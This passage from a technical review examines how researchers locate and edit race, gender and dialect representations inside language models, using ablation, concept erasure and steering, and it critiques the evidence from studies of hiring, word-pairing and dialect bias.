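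The ablated features may not be specifically about race either. Some of those with the highest attribution fire on dates, computer code and technical writing. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to certain groups. But these features could also help the model keep to the required format or commit to one label, in which case ablating them might make its labels more even simply by making it less certain. Across all tasks, ablating attribution features made the output about 30% less predictable to a second language model, but only 3.4% less predictable for the most successful set.

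The effect also depended on the order of the label and the word. When the model had to write the label first, every ablation of race features increased racial skew and reduced accuracy. On Winogender, a separate test of how models interpret pronouns, ablation raised accuracy on sentences that contradict gender stereotypes from 69.6% to between 78.3% and 79.6%. All four ways of choosing features helped about equally, including some that had slightly increased gender skew in the job lists. This makes it doubtful that the improvement came from removing the particular associations each method selected.

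### Ablating a few neurons

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power, so some researchers have gone back to neurons. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". They studied two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Salamandra 2B, a model with extensive training in Spanish. They scored each neuron by

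score = average over prompt pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

The final layer had the highest average score in every model, language and category tested. This may be weak evidence of where bias is located, because the score doesn't adjust for how large a neuron's activations usually are. A layer with large activations would tend to score highly for any change of wording.

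Martra and colleagues argue that each category, such as religion or age, has largely its own neurons, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In the smaller Llama model, the overlap between the top neurons for two categories was typically about 0.30 in English, measured as the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For lists of equal length, this means that each shares about 46% of its neurons with the other.

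Ablating the top neurons had mixed effects on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The scores below are for questions about religion that don't contain enough information to answer. Zero means no leaning, and a positive score means the answers lean towards stereotypes.

| Neurons ablated | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.33% | 6.00% |
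| 5 | 3.67% | 6.67% |
| 20 | not reported | 1.50% |
| 40 | 6.67% | not reported |

Martra and colleagues attribute the reversals to the absolute value in their formula, which discards the sign of each difference. A neuron that strengthens a stereotype can therefore score as highly as one that weakens it, and ablating both has an unpredictable result. Ablating the same five neurons also changed the generated text in both directions. A police officer approaching a Black man no longer threatened to shoot him and instead said he would search him, but a Latino family's new neighbours "started to hate them". An earlier study of BERT by Voria and colleagues selected only neurons that push towards the stereotyped answer, and ablating those consistently made the model less confident in it.

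Chance may also explain some of the change in scores. BBQ has 600 questions of this kind about religion, so switching five answers from the stereotyped group to the other would lower the smaller model's score from 5.33% to 3.67%. The model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on general tests, but this is less impressive given that the researchers ablated at most 40 of its 131,072 neurons.

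### Neurons at the last step

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, use attribution instead of raw differences. What they call neurons are the entries of the final activation, which the model converts directly into word probabilities. Their forward method gives the model a stereotyped description, as in "The gender of this sensitive person is", and measures how certain it is about the group. The measure is 1/H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities p that the model gives to the groups:

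H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when the model gives all groups equal probability and approaches zero as the probability concentrates on one group. Integrated gradients then show which entries contribute most to that concentration. The backward method starts from the group and finds the entries that make the model use different descriptive words for different groups.

The researchers set the highest-scoring entries to a fixed number. They tested the method on WinoBias, in which the model chooses a pronoun for a person with a stereotypically male or female job. Llama 3.1 8B originally chose the stereotyped pronoun 62.6% of the time and the other 37.4%, a gap of 25.3 percentage points. The forward method cut the gap to 5.1 points and the backward method to 1.0. Overwriting the same number of random entries left gaps of 25.7 and 19.7 points, so the choice of entries mattered.

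The improvement was smaller on StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence. For gender, the forward method reduced the preference for the stereotyped option from 77.3% to 68.8%, where 50% would be balanced. Even this result may be too favourable, because Lin and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings on the same questions they used to report the results. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each type of bias, and their final scores for Llama 3.1 match the scores from that search almost exactly.

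The chosen settings for StereoSet overwrite between 10% and 30% of the final activation, or roughly 410 to 1,230 of its 4,096 entries, which is too many to call a small set of bias neurons. The intervention comes after the last layer, so it changes how the model turns its final activation into words but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Those layers may still represent the person's gender and everything the model associates with it.

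## Removing or strengthening an attribute inside the model

Lin and colleagues' edit comes after the last layer, so it doesn't affect what the layers compute about a person. Other researchers edit the residual stream in earlier layers. Most try to remove race or gender from it, but Sun and colleagues made a model's answers less stereotyped by strengthening its representation of race.

### Linear erasure

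Gonen and Goldberg found that gender survives the removal of one direction, which led researchers to try removing more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then remove the classifier's direction from each vector, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with the gender direction. They then train a new classifier on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than guessing the most common label.

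On word vectors that leaned strongly male or female, 35 rounds of removing learned directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer could still predict it correctly 85.0% of the time. Removing ten learned directions lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing the differences within ten hand-picked word pairs, such as she–he, lowered it only to 80.7%.

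Removing 35 directions may be more than the task requires. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one direction, the difference between the two group averages, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbs the rest of the vectors less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. The average score is then the same for every group, and variation around it can only add to the expected error, at least with the usual error measures.

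The method, whose name is short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation. W rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and for the data used to compute the edit. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still recover the attribute. But more elaborate methods are not always clearly better. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), simply matching group averages made an existing classifier predict the intended gender more than 99.5% of the time in all three models tested, about as often as the paper's nonlinear method did. A new classifier trained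 on the edited activations would be a harder test.

Retraining a classifier after erasing an attribute can also bring back much of the bias that the erasure removed. *LEACE* describes a test in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations on short biographies. Erasing gender from the activations lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also cut the typical difference between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised that difference to 0.158.

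A likely reason is that erasure equalises the averages of men and women over all the biographies, while the averages of male and female nurses can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict between overall and within-label erasure is unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the task, as gender is with profession. With two groups and two task labels, an edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each label only by removing all linear information about the task. The paper's experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any activations.

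### Moving an activation to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edit language models with a related method called affine concept editing. It moves every activation to the same position along the race direction, halfway between the two groups, and does the same for gender. They first average the activations for each group over all token positions, which gives r₊ and r₋ at each layer. The direction is

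u = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), rescaled to length 1

where σ contains the standard deviation of each entry in the activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ gives less weight to entries that vary a lot anyway. The midpoint is

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model runs, they change the activation v at every token and layer to

v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u

where the sum has one term for race and one for gender.

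For the invented activations of Jamal and Greg, the direction without the division by σ is again (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint is 4.5. The activation for Jamal's first application lies at 7.4 along this direction, so the edit moves it back by 2.9 to the midpoint, from (3, 7) to (1.26, 4.68).

| Text | Before | Position before | After | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application, Jamal | (3, 7) | 7.4 | (1.26, 4.68) | 4.5 |
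| Second application, Jamal | (7, 3) | 6.6 | (5.74, 1.32) | 4.5 |
| First application, Greg | (4, −1) | 1.6 | (5.74, 1.32) | 4.5 |
| Second application, Greg | (0, 3) | 2.4 | (1.26, 4.68) | 4.5 |

Both names now have the same average, (3.5, 3), so no linear classifier can separate them across the four texts. But the two versions of each application still differ. Suppose the model recommends an interview whenever the first number is above 3. Only Greg would get an interview on the first application, and only Jamal on the second. The two names would have equal interview rates, even though changing the name changes the outcome on both applications.

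Dividing by σ also has a drawback. In this example, it would change the direction to about (0.65, 0.76) and leave the group averages about 0.3 apart after the edit. Karvonen and Marks's method therefore lacks LEACE's guarantee, even on the texts used to compute the direction, so the evidence that it works has to come from the model's decisions.

Moving activations to the midpoint was safer than setting their position to zero. In early trials, zeroing worked on Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example above, the four texts have positions from 1.6 to 7.4, so an activation at zero would be unlike any the model computed for them.

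### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed bias from models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this held in more realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, varied the candidate's name, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With little other context, the four open-weight models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

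The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page to the prompts. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

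Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o again found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which uses the same résumés, reports smaller effects of 3–5%. However, it describes Grok 4.1 Fast as openly discussing demographic factors that other models leave out.

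The direction of these gaps may surprise readers who know the field experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found the same direction in most recent models, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a name suggesting a Black or a White candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, but nine of 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. These gaps are smaller than Karvonen and Marks's, perhaps because the prompts gave the firm, job title and location but not a description of the company's culture.

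### Effects and costs of the edit

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open-weight models. They computed the directions from short scenarios written by a language model, then applied them to the real résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. These directions transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's race subspace, which worked poorly on some new prompt formats.

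The edit also reduced bias when the only cue was membership in a college's alumni network. The directions came from scenarios about people with different names, so this result suggests that names and colleges affect the decision partly through the same direction. It is also Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to a college's prestige. A comparison with random directions would strengthen this evidence, because Nguyen and Tan found that removing a random subspace could reduce hiring bias almost as well as editing the race subspace.

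Interview rates can also miss some of the remaining bias, because a name can change individual decisions in both directions while the rates stay equal, as in the example with Jamal and Greg. Counting the résumés on which the edited model's decision still depends on the name would reveal this bias.

The table shows how the edit affected general ability and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

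| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Gemma 3 12B had the largest drop in MMLU score, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for changes in acceptance, cannot account for all of this rise. Closing a racial gap of 12 points entirely by accepting more White candidates would raise the overall rate by 6 points, and closing the gender gap, which was generally smaller, would add less. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards all candidates. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8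 points.

### Making a model recognise race

Sun and colleagues propose the opposite remedy for word-pairing tests, strengthening the model's representation of race. Alignment had made Llama 3 70B reject nearly all openly racist statements but pair "black" with bad things more often. They argue that an aligned model becomes cautious when it represents race, but that it processes "black" and "white" as colours, so the words don't trigger this caution. Consistent with this, 93.6% of pairings were stereotypical when the prompt explicitly called the words colours, almost the same as the 91.4% when their meaning was ambiguous. Names that suggest race brought the share below chance.

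If the explanation is right, making the model represent race should reduce the stereotypical pairings. Sun and colleagues tested this on the aligned Llama 3 8B. They saved the activations of the two colour words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them at the same words in the pairing prompts, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The share of stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. It fell most for weapons, from 90.0% to 57.5%, and least for guilt, from 100% to 82.5%. Insertions in early layers worked best, and those after layer 18 had little or no effect, perhaps because the model had already passed the colour meaning on to other words.

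Any disturbance that made the model's choices more random could also explain this result, because it would move a share of 97.3% towards 50%. Inserting activations from a phrase such as "Color: black and white" would show how much of the drop comes from race in particular.

A second experiment is harder to explain by randomness. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. When they changed only the first 20 layers, the share of stereotypical pairings fell to about 42%, which is below chance. Changing only the last 12 layers lowered it to 58.7%.

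Fine-tuning the early layers also cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from 61.1% to 11.5%, and its biased answers to BBQ questions about Black and White people from 46.5% to 26.4%. However, the share of responses with no clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Fine-tuning all the layers raised it to 16.8%.

The figure of 61.1% points to a gap in the argument. Sun and colleagues tested behaviour mainly on the 70B model, which rejected nearly all openly racist statements, but did the patching and interventions on the 8B model, which agreed with most of them. The 8B model therefore shows much less of the caution that recognising race is supposed to trigger. Its internals may not explain why the 70B model rejects openly racist statements but still pairs words in biased ways.

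### Whether the colour association is racial bias

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the intention behind it. This is a reasonable standard for judging what a chatbot writes, because a person who sees "black" next to "guilty" cannot check which meaning the model's activations represent.

The evidence that alignment strengthened an association with the word "black" is much better than the evidence that it strengthened a stereotype of Black people. English uses "black" for bad things in words such as "blacklist" and "blackmail", and many guns are black, so a model could learn these pairings without linking them to any group of people. The below-chance result for names supports this explanation.

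The two could still have a common source. Negative uses of the colour word and negative writing about Black people both appear in training text, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know where the association comes from. Repeating the test in a language that usually uses different words for Black people and the colour could help identify the source. If the colour word were still as strongly paired with guilt and weapons, race would be an unlikely explanation.

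### When to remove and when to strengthen

Removing race can help in hiring and strengthening it can help in word pairing because the model fails at the two tasks for different reasons. In the hiring prompts, the model infers race from a name or a college and its decision shifts, although race has no bearing on the job. Removing the difference between the groups removes the cause of that shift. In the word pairs, the aligned model does not seem to represent race, so there is little to remove. The midpoint edit would move "black" and "white" to the same position along a direction computed from names. This would probably do little, because their meanings as colours would remain intact.

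The two studies may also have found the same tendency. When a name reveals race, aligned models favour Black people in both tasks, inviting Black candidates to more interviews and pairing Black names with fewer negative words. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment explain why newer models no longer favour White candidates. If the tendency is the same, strengthening race in a hiring model could widen the gap in interview invitations, and removing it from a model that answers questions about racism could make the answers worse. Neither study tested its remedy on the other's task.

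A low bias score can mean that a model has lost an ability it needs. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested eight models on naming the gender indicated in a sentence. The bias score was based on the difference between the probabilities of female and male words, so 0 meant no difference. The researchers computed a gender direction by giving more weight to sentences with larger differences, then removed each activation's component along that direction at one layer. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B. But many of the sentences still contained gendered words, and a model that named the gender correctly would get a high score on them. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the models becoming less able to recognize the gender a sentence indicates.

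This edit sets the position to zero, which is neutral only if zero lies between the two groups. When Cyberey and colleagues applied it to a separate pronoun test in Qwen 1.8B, most activations lay on the female side of zero, even for sentences where the model preferred "he". The edit left much of the male bias in place until the researchers shifted the activations by an average computed from the new test. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint serves the same purpose, but they computed it only once, from the invented scenarios, and it still worked on real résumés.

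A general-purpose model needs an edit that applies only where the attribute is causing harm. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear classifier to estimate, from the last token's activation, whether the model is about to give a stereotyped answer. If so, the method adds a steering vector, which is the average difference between activations for 110 questions followed by an unbiased answer and the same questions followed by a biased one. The table gives accuracy on BBQ.

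| Model | No steering | Steering every time | Steering when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.60% | 52.84% | 74.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.00% | 62.21% | 90.22% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.22% | 59.76% | 73.43% |

The trigger clearly matters, and it protects the models' other abilities. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score went from 68.37% to 68.34%. But the steering vector may make the model less willing to choose anyone, rather than represent fairness, because in the published example the unbiased answer is "Not enough information" and the biased one names a person. That would explain why constant steering reduced Llama 3 8B's stereotyped answers to questions without enough information but lowered its overall accuracy, since many BBQ questions do have an answer in the text.

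The BBQ results are probably too favourable as well, because Li and colleagues trained the trigger on most of the same questions. They also tested the method on a separate set of questions, UNQOVER, and it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 20.84% to 58.01%. But the text never contains the answer to an UNQOVER question, so a model that had only learned to decline to answer would also do well.

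## Evidence from dialect

The experiments so far mostly signal race or gender with a label, a name or a pronoun, which a researcher can swap without changing the rest of the text. Dialect is harder to isolate, because rewriting a Standard American English sentence in African American English changes its grammar, spelling and tokens, often in several places at once. Readers may also take the same sentence as a sign of the writer's region, social class and race. A direction that separates the two varieties could therefore represent any of these attributes, or only that the model has seen less text in one variety.

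### Dialect markers and tokens

Dialect markers are the grammatical forms that set a variety apart, and they follow rules. In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation, so "I ain't doing no dishes" means "I'm not doing any dishes". Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "He be working" means he usually works, whereas "he working", without "is", means he is working now. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* that a model may accept "He be working" as valid but explain it as relaxed Standard English, which misses this distinction.

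Some dialect markers reveal more about the speaker than others. Negative concord is weak evidence of race because it is also common in Appalachian English and many working-class varieties, while habitual "be" is more distinctive.

Spelling affects how a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a word. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gives the example of "buildin'", which a tokenizer might split into three tokens while keeping "building" as one. Across seven tokenizers, tweets in African American English took an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their Standard American English versions.

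### Judgements about the speaker

The best-known evidence that dialect affects a model's judgement of people comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two varieties and rate the speakers. They gave 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in both varieties. In one setting, 2,019 tweets in African American English each had a translation with the same meaning. A typical prompt quoted the tweet and asked the model to complete "a person who says this tends to be". The association of an adjective with the dialect is

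q = average over pairs of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard American English)]

For instance, if "lazy" had a probability of 0.02 after one version of a tweet and 0.01 after the other, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69.

Although the prompts never mentioned race, the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three words were also among the five that Americans most often chose for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about Black people directly, the models' top adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant", but their top adjectives for the dialect were all negative.

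The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the Standard American English speakers. The tweets had nothing to do with a crime, so any difference in how the models treated the two groups is indefensible.

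Alignment did not remove the association between dialect and stereotyped adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues measured the strength of a stereotype as the average q for the adjectives from the 1933 survey minus the average for other adjectives. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, the strength fell from 0.135 to −0.119 for direct questions about race. For dialect, it rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a change that could be due to chance. A value of 0.187 means the dialect raised the probability of stereotyped adjectives by about 21% relative to the others, a shift that is modest in each judgement but consistent.

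One possible reason is that reward models, which score answers during alignment, do not consistently favour either Standard American English or African American English. Elle tested ten reward models on the same problems in both varieties. On average, they favoured Standard American English for programming problems and African American English for planning problems.

Later work has found dialect bias in other settings, but naming the dialect does not always reduce the bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models associate dialect speakers with traits such as "uneducated", and do so more strongly when the prompt names the dialect than when it contains text written in the dialect. Alignment may have made models cautious about race but not about people who speak a regional dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in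 Language Models* (2026) finds more bias when a model compares two versions of a tweet than when it rates each separately.

The effects of dialect extend to tasks that don't involve judging the speaker. When Zhou and colleagues converted exam questions into African American English, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logic puzzles. Its explanations also became simpler. Lost information could account for part of the drop, because a language model did the converting and only 93.7% of the questions kept their meaning when converted back.

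### Parallel texts, layer by layer

Elle studied nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each pair of texts, Elle averaged the activations over all tokens at every layer and computed the cosine between the two averages. Some pairs consisted of a tweet and a version that a person had rewritten in Standard American English. Others consisted of a standard text and a version produced by a program that applied the rules of one of five dialects. For comparison, Elle damaged standard texts by deleting, inserting or swapping characters or changing capitals, and translated standard texts into six languages.

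For all the altered texts, similarity to the original was low at the start, where the tokens differ, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. At the last layer, dialect texts were closer to the original than texts altered by 10 of the 11 kinds of noise and translation, so dialect looks like a mild disturbance by this measure.

On ReDial, a set of reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten, accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower for the dialect versions, while noise and translation lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. The gap remains in GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, which scored 91.1% on the standard versions and 88.0% on the dialect versions when using written reasoning.

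The similarity curves average over every token, so they probably miss differences that affect a model's answers. If a model misreads one habitual "be", its answer could change while the average for a long text hardly moves. Activations also tend to point in a narrow range of directions, as Ethayarajh found in older models, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that two texts have the same effect.

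A probe trained on the activation at the point where the model answers could tell the varieties apart with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. Elle then made the models read the text one character at a time, to remove differences in how the tokenizer splits words. The probe's accuracy was still 86.4% to 99.6%, and the gap in answer accuracy widened in five models and narrowed in four. Uneven tokenization at the time of reading is therefore not the main cause of the gap, although it could still have affected what the models learned in training. The probe's accuracy is limited evidence that the models represent dialect in particular, because a probe might separate clean text from text with random typing errors just as easily.

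Elle's other measurements allow a closer comparison with noise. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and the table gives it relative to the original text. The last column compares gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to the model's parameters. A value of 1 would mean that training on either version changes the parameters in the same direction.

| Change to a ReDial problem | Relative perplexity | Gradient similarity to original |
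|---|---|---|
| African American English | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Delete 15% of characters | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| Insert characters at a rate of 5% | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| Swap 5% of characters | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Random capitals | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Two unrelated problems in Standard American English had a gradient similarity of 0.57, so models would learn more similar things from them than from two versions of the same problem. Elle takes this as a sign that dialect makes content harder to learn. But random capitalization, which carries no information about the speaker, has the same effect.

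The deletions are more informative because they make a text more unexpected than the dialect does but reduce the models' accuracy less. Unfamiliarity, at least as perplexity measures it, therefore cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. Models may guess the original wording after random deletions but misread a grammatical marker that has its own meaning. Some rewritten problems may also be slightly less precise than the originals.

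### Silent correction

A model can also fail to keep to the variety a person writes in. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered speakers of ten varieties of English overwhelmingly in Standard American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines this tendency in six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

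The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English and had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into Standard American English. They split both versions into a context and a continuation, then measured which continuation the model found more probable:

preference(context) = log P(standard continuation | context) − log P(dialect continuation | context)

The bias score adds the preference after the standard context to the preference after the dialect context for each tweet, then averages these sums over all tweets. The score was positive in every model, ranging from 34.9 in Llama 3.1 70B to 89.3 in Gemma 3 27B. In one example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

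A model can score high even when the dialect context changes its predictions. For example, if its preference for the standard continuation is 40 after a standard context and 20 after a dialect context, the score is 60, although the dialect context has halved the preference. The tweets also contain spellings such as "Fone" and "Upp", which are improbable in any context. The machine translations use conventional spelling, so part of the score must reflect rare spellings rather than grammar.

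Asking the models to choose between the two continuations gave less stable results. After a dialect context, Phi-4 chose the dialect continuation 40.1% of the time and Gemma 3 chose it 63.4% of the time. When the researchers cut the tweets at the midpoint instead of at a shift in meaning, Phi-4's rate rose to 60.1%. They attribute the change to missing or repeated words where the mismatched halves meet, so they rely mainly on the probability score, which hardly changed.

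The tweets were sorted into four classes to find which markers trigger the preference: unusual auxiliaries such as "we was", markers of aspect such as habitual "be", words before the verb as in "she done finished", and sentence-level constructions, mainly negative concord. The bias score was positive for all four classes and highest for the last in every model. However, the classes contain different tweets, and the score adds up log probabilities over a whole continuation, so tweets with negative concord might score higher because they are longer or contain other markers. A better test would change only "nobody" to "anybody" in the same tweet.

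Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight individual markers, including habitual "be" and "ain't". Each one evoked stereotypes about the speaker, and texts with more markers evoked stronger stereotypes.

### Tracing and steering the dialect

The silent-correction study then used causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose layers for steering. It added random noise to the initial vectors of the dialect markers, restored the original activation at one layer and token at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards the dialect continuation. It kept the four layers where restoration produced the largest shift.

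Restoring these layers makes the model continue in African American English, so they carry information about the markers that helps the model match the dialect. The paper instead describes them as carrying the model's preference between the varieties. The test does not locate whatever makes the model revert to Standard American English.

For each layer, they computed a dialect direction as the difference of means between 7,000 pairs of contexts. They then steered every token with

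h′ = h + β w v

where v is the direction with length 1, w is the layer's share of the effect found by tracing, and β sets the overall strength. In Phi-4, the bias score fell from 60.6 to 48.2, and the model chose the dialect continuation after a dialect context 58.3% of the time, up from 39.3%. Choices after a standard context changed by less than 3 points in all six models. Steering four random layers achieved about two thirds of the reduction in Phi-4's bias score but less than a third in Llama 3.1 70B, so the importance of the traced layers varies between models.

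Three native speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 contexts, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They found exaggerated dialect in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the unsteered ones. This is the best evidence that the direction captures more than bad spelling, since a general tendency towards errors would be unlikely to make the writing sound more natural. But the paper reports no comparison with a random direction or one computed from misspelled text, so it is unclear how much of the change in the bias score is specific to the dialect.

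Work on Arabic supports the idea that a direction can represent a particular variety. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) studied two models trained for Arabic, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that were often active for one variety but not for most others. Less than 1% of the MLP neurons met this description, and the part of the residual stream they write to covered only 5% to 21% of the dialect directions.

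When the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic, strengthening the neurons produced no dialect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ALLaM, adding the direction for Moroccan Arabic raised a score for Moroccan output to 0.293, and adding the Egyptian direction raised the Egyptian score to 0.215. The Saudi direction reached only 0.046, so the method does not work equally well for every dialect. The score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the probability that a text is dialectal by the probability that it is in the intended dialect, so generic non-standard Arabic would score low.

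The neurons are less specific to individual dialects. In ALLaM, the neuron sets for two dialects had an average overlap of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for a dialect and Modern Standard Arabic. The dialects may share colloquial grammar, or some of the neurons may respond to anything other than the standard.

### Three readings of a dialect direction

A direction that separates African American English from Standard American English could represent the variety itself, the people who speak it, or unfamiliar text. The steering results support the first interpretation, because moving along the direction changes the grammar and wording of the model's output. Unfamiliarity probably contributes, but Elle's comparison with deleted characters shows that it cannot explain all the lost accuracy. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and noisy text, and report that neither a general bias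 against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text explains the stereotypes.

The evidence that models represent a dialect's speakers is weaker in their internals than in their behaviour. The adjectives in Hofmann and colleagues' study closely resemble old stereotypes of Black Americans, but neither Elle nor the silent-correction study tested whether a dialect direction affects such judgements. A model could link "ain't" to "ignorant" directly, without representing the speaker as Black, because characters mocked in fiction and jokes often speak that way. That would fit Tonneau and colleagues' finding that OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from requests in African American English, yet answered them differently.

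One experiment could separate the three readings. It would use four versions of the same texts:

- Standard American English.
- African American English with conventional spelling.
- Standard American English with enough random errors to match the dialect's perplexity.
- Standard American English with a note that the writer is Black.

The differences in mean activations between the first version and each of the others give a dialect direction, a noise direction and a race direction. The researcher would then take new texts in African American English and shift their activations to the standard texts' average along one direction at a time. After each edit, the researcher would record the adjectives the model uses to describe the writer and the variety of English in which it continues the text. Removing the dialect direction should change the results under every interpretation, so the other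 two edits are the ones that help distinguish between interpretations.

| The dialect direction mainly represents | Removing the race direction | Removing the noise direction |
|---|---|---|
| The variety | Little change | Little change |
| Its speakers | Less stereotyped adjectives | Little change |
| Unfamiliar text | Little change | Changes in both adjectives and continuation |

The three directions may overlap, and the sizes of the changes would then show how much each contributes. Random directions should serve as a control, since removing a random subspace reduced hiring bias in Nguyen and Tan's experiments. The race direction should come from names as well as notes, because different cues for race can act through different parts of an activation. Adding Appalachian texts with negative concord would test whether the dialect direction responds to a marker that many White speakers share.

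Speech models would allow an even cleaner test, because two recordings can differ in accent while the words and grammar stay the same. Hofmann and colleagues used only text in their experiments, but they suggest extending their method to speech models. This could also reveal prejudice against regional accents within African American English.

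## Evidence from cultural knowledge across languages

Researchers who look for culture inside a model first have to choose something measurable to stand for it, because a culture has no equivalent of the grammatical forms they can list and count in a dialect. Their choice affects what they find.

### What researchers count as a culture

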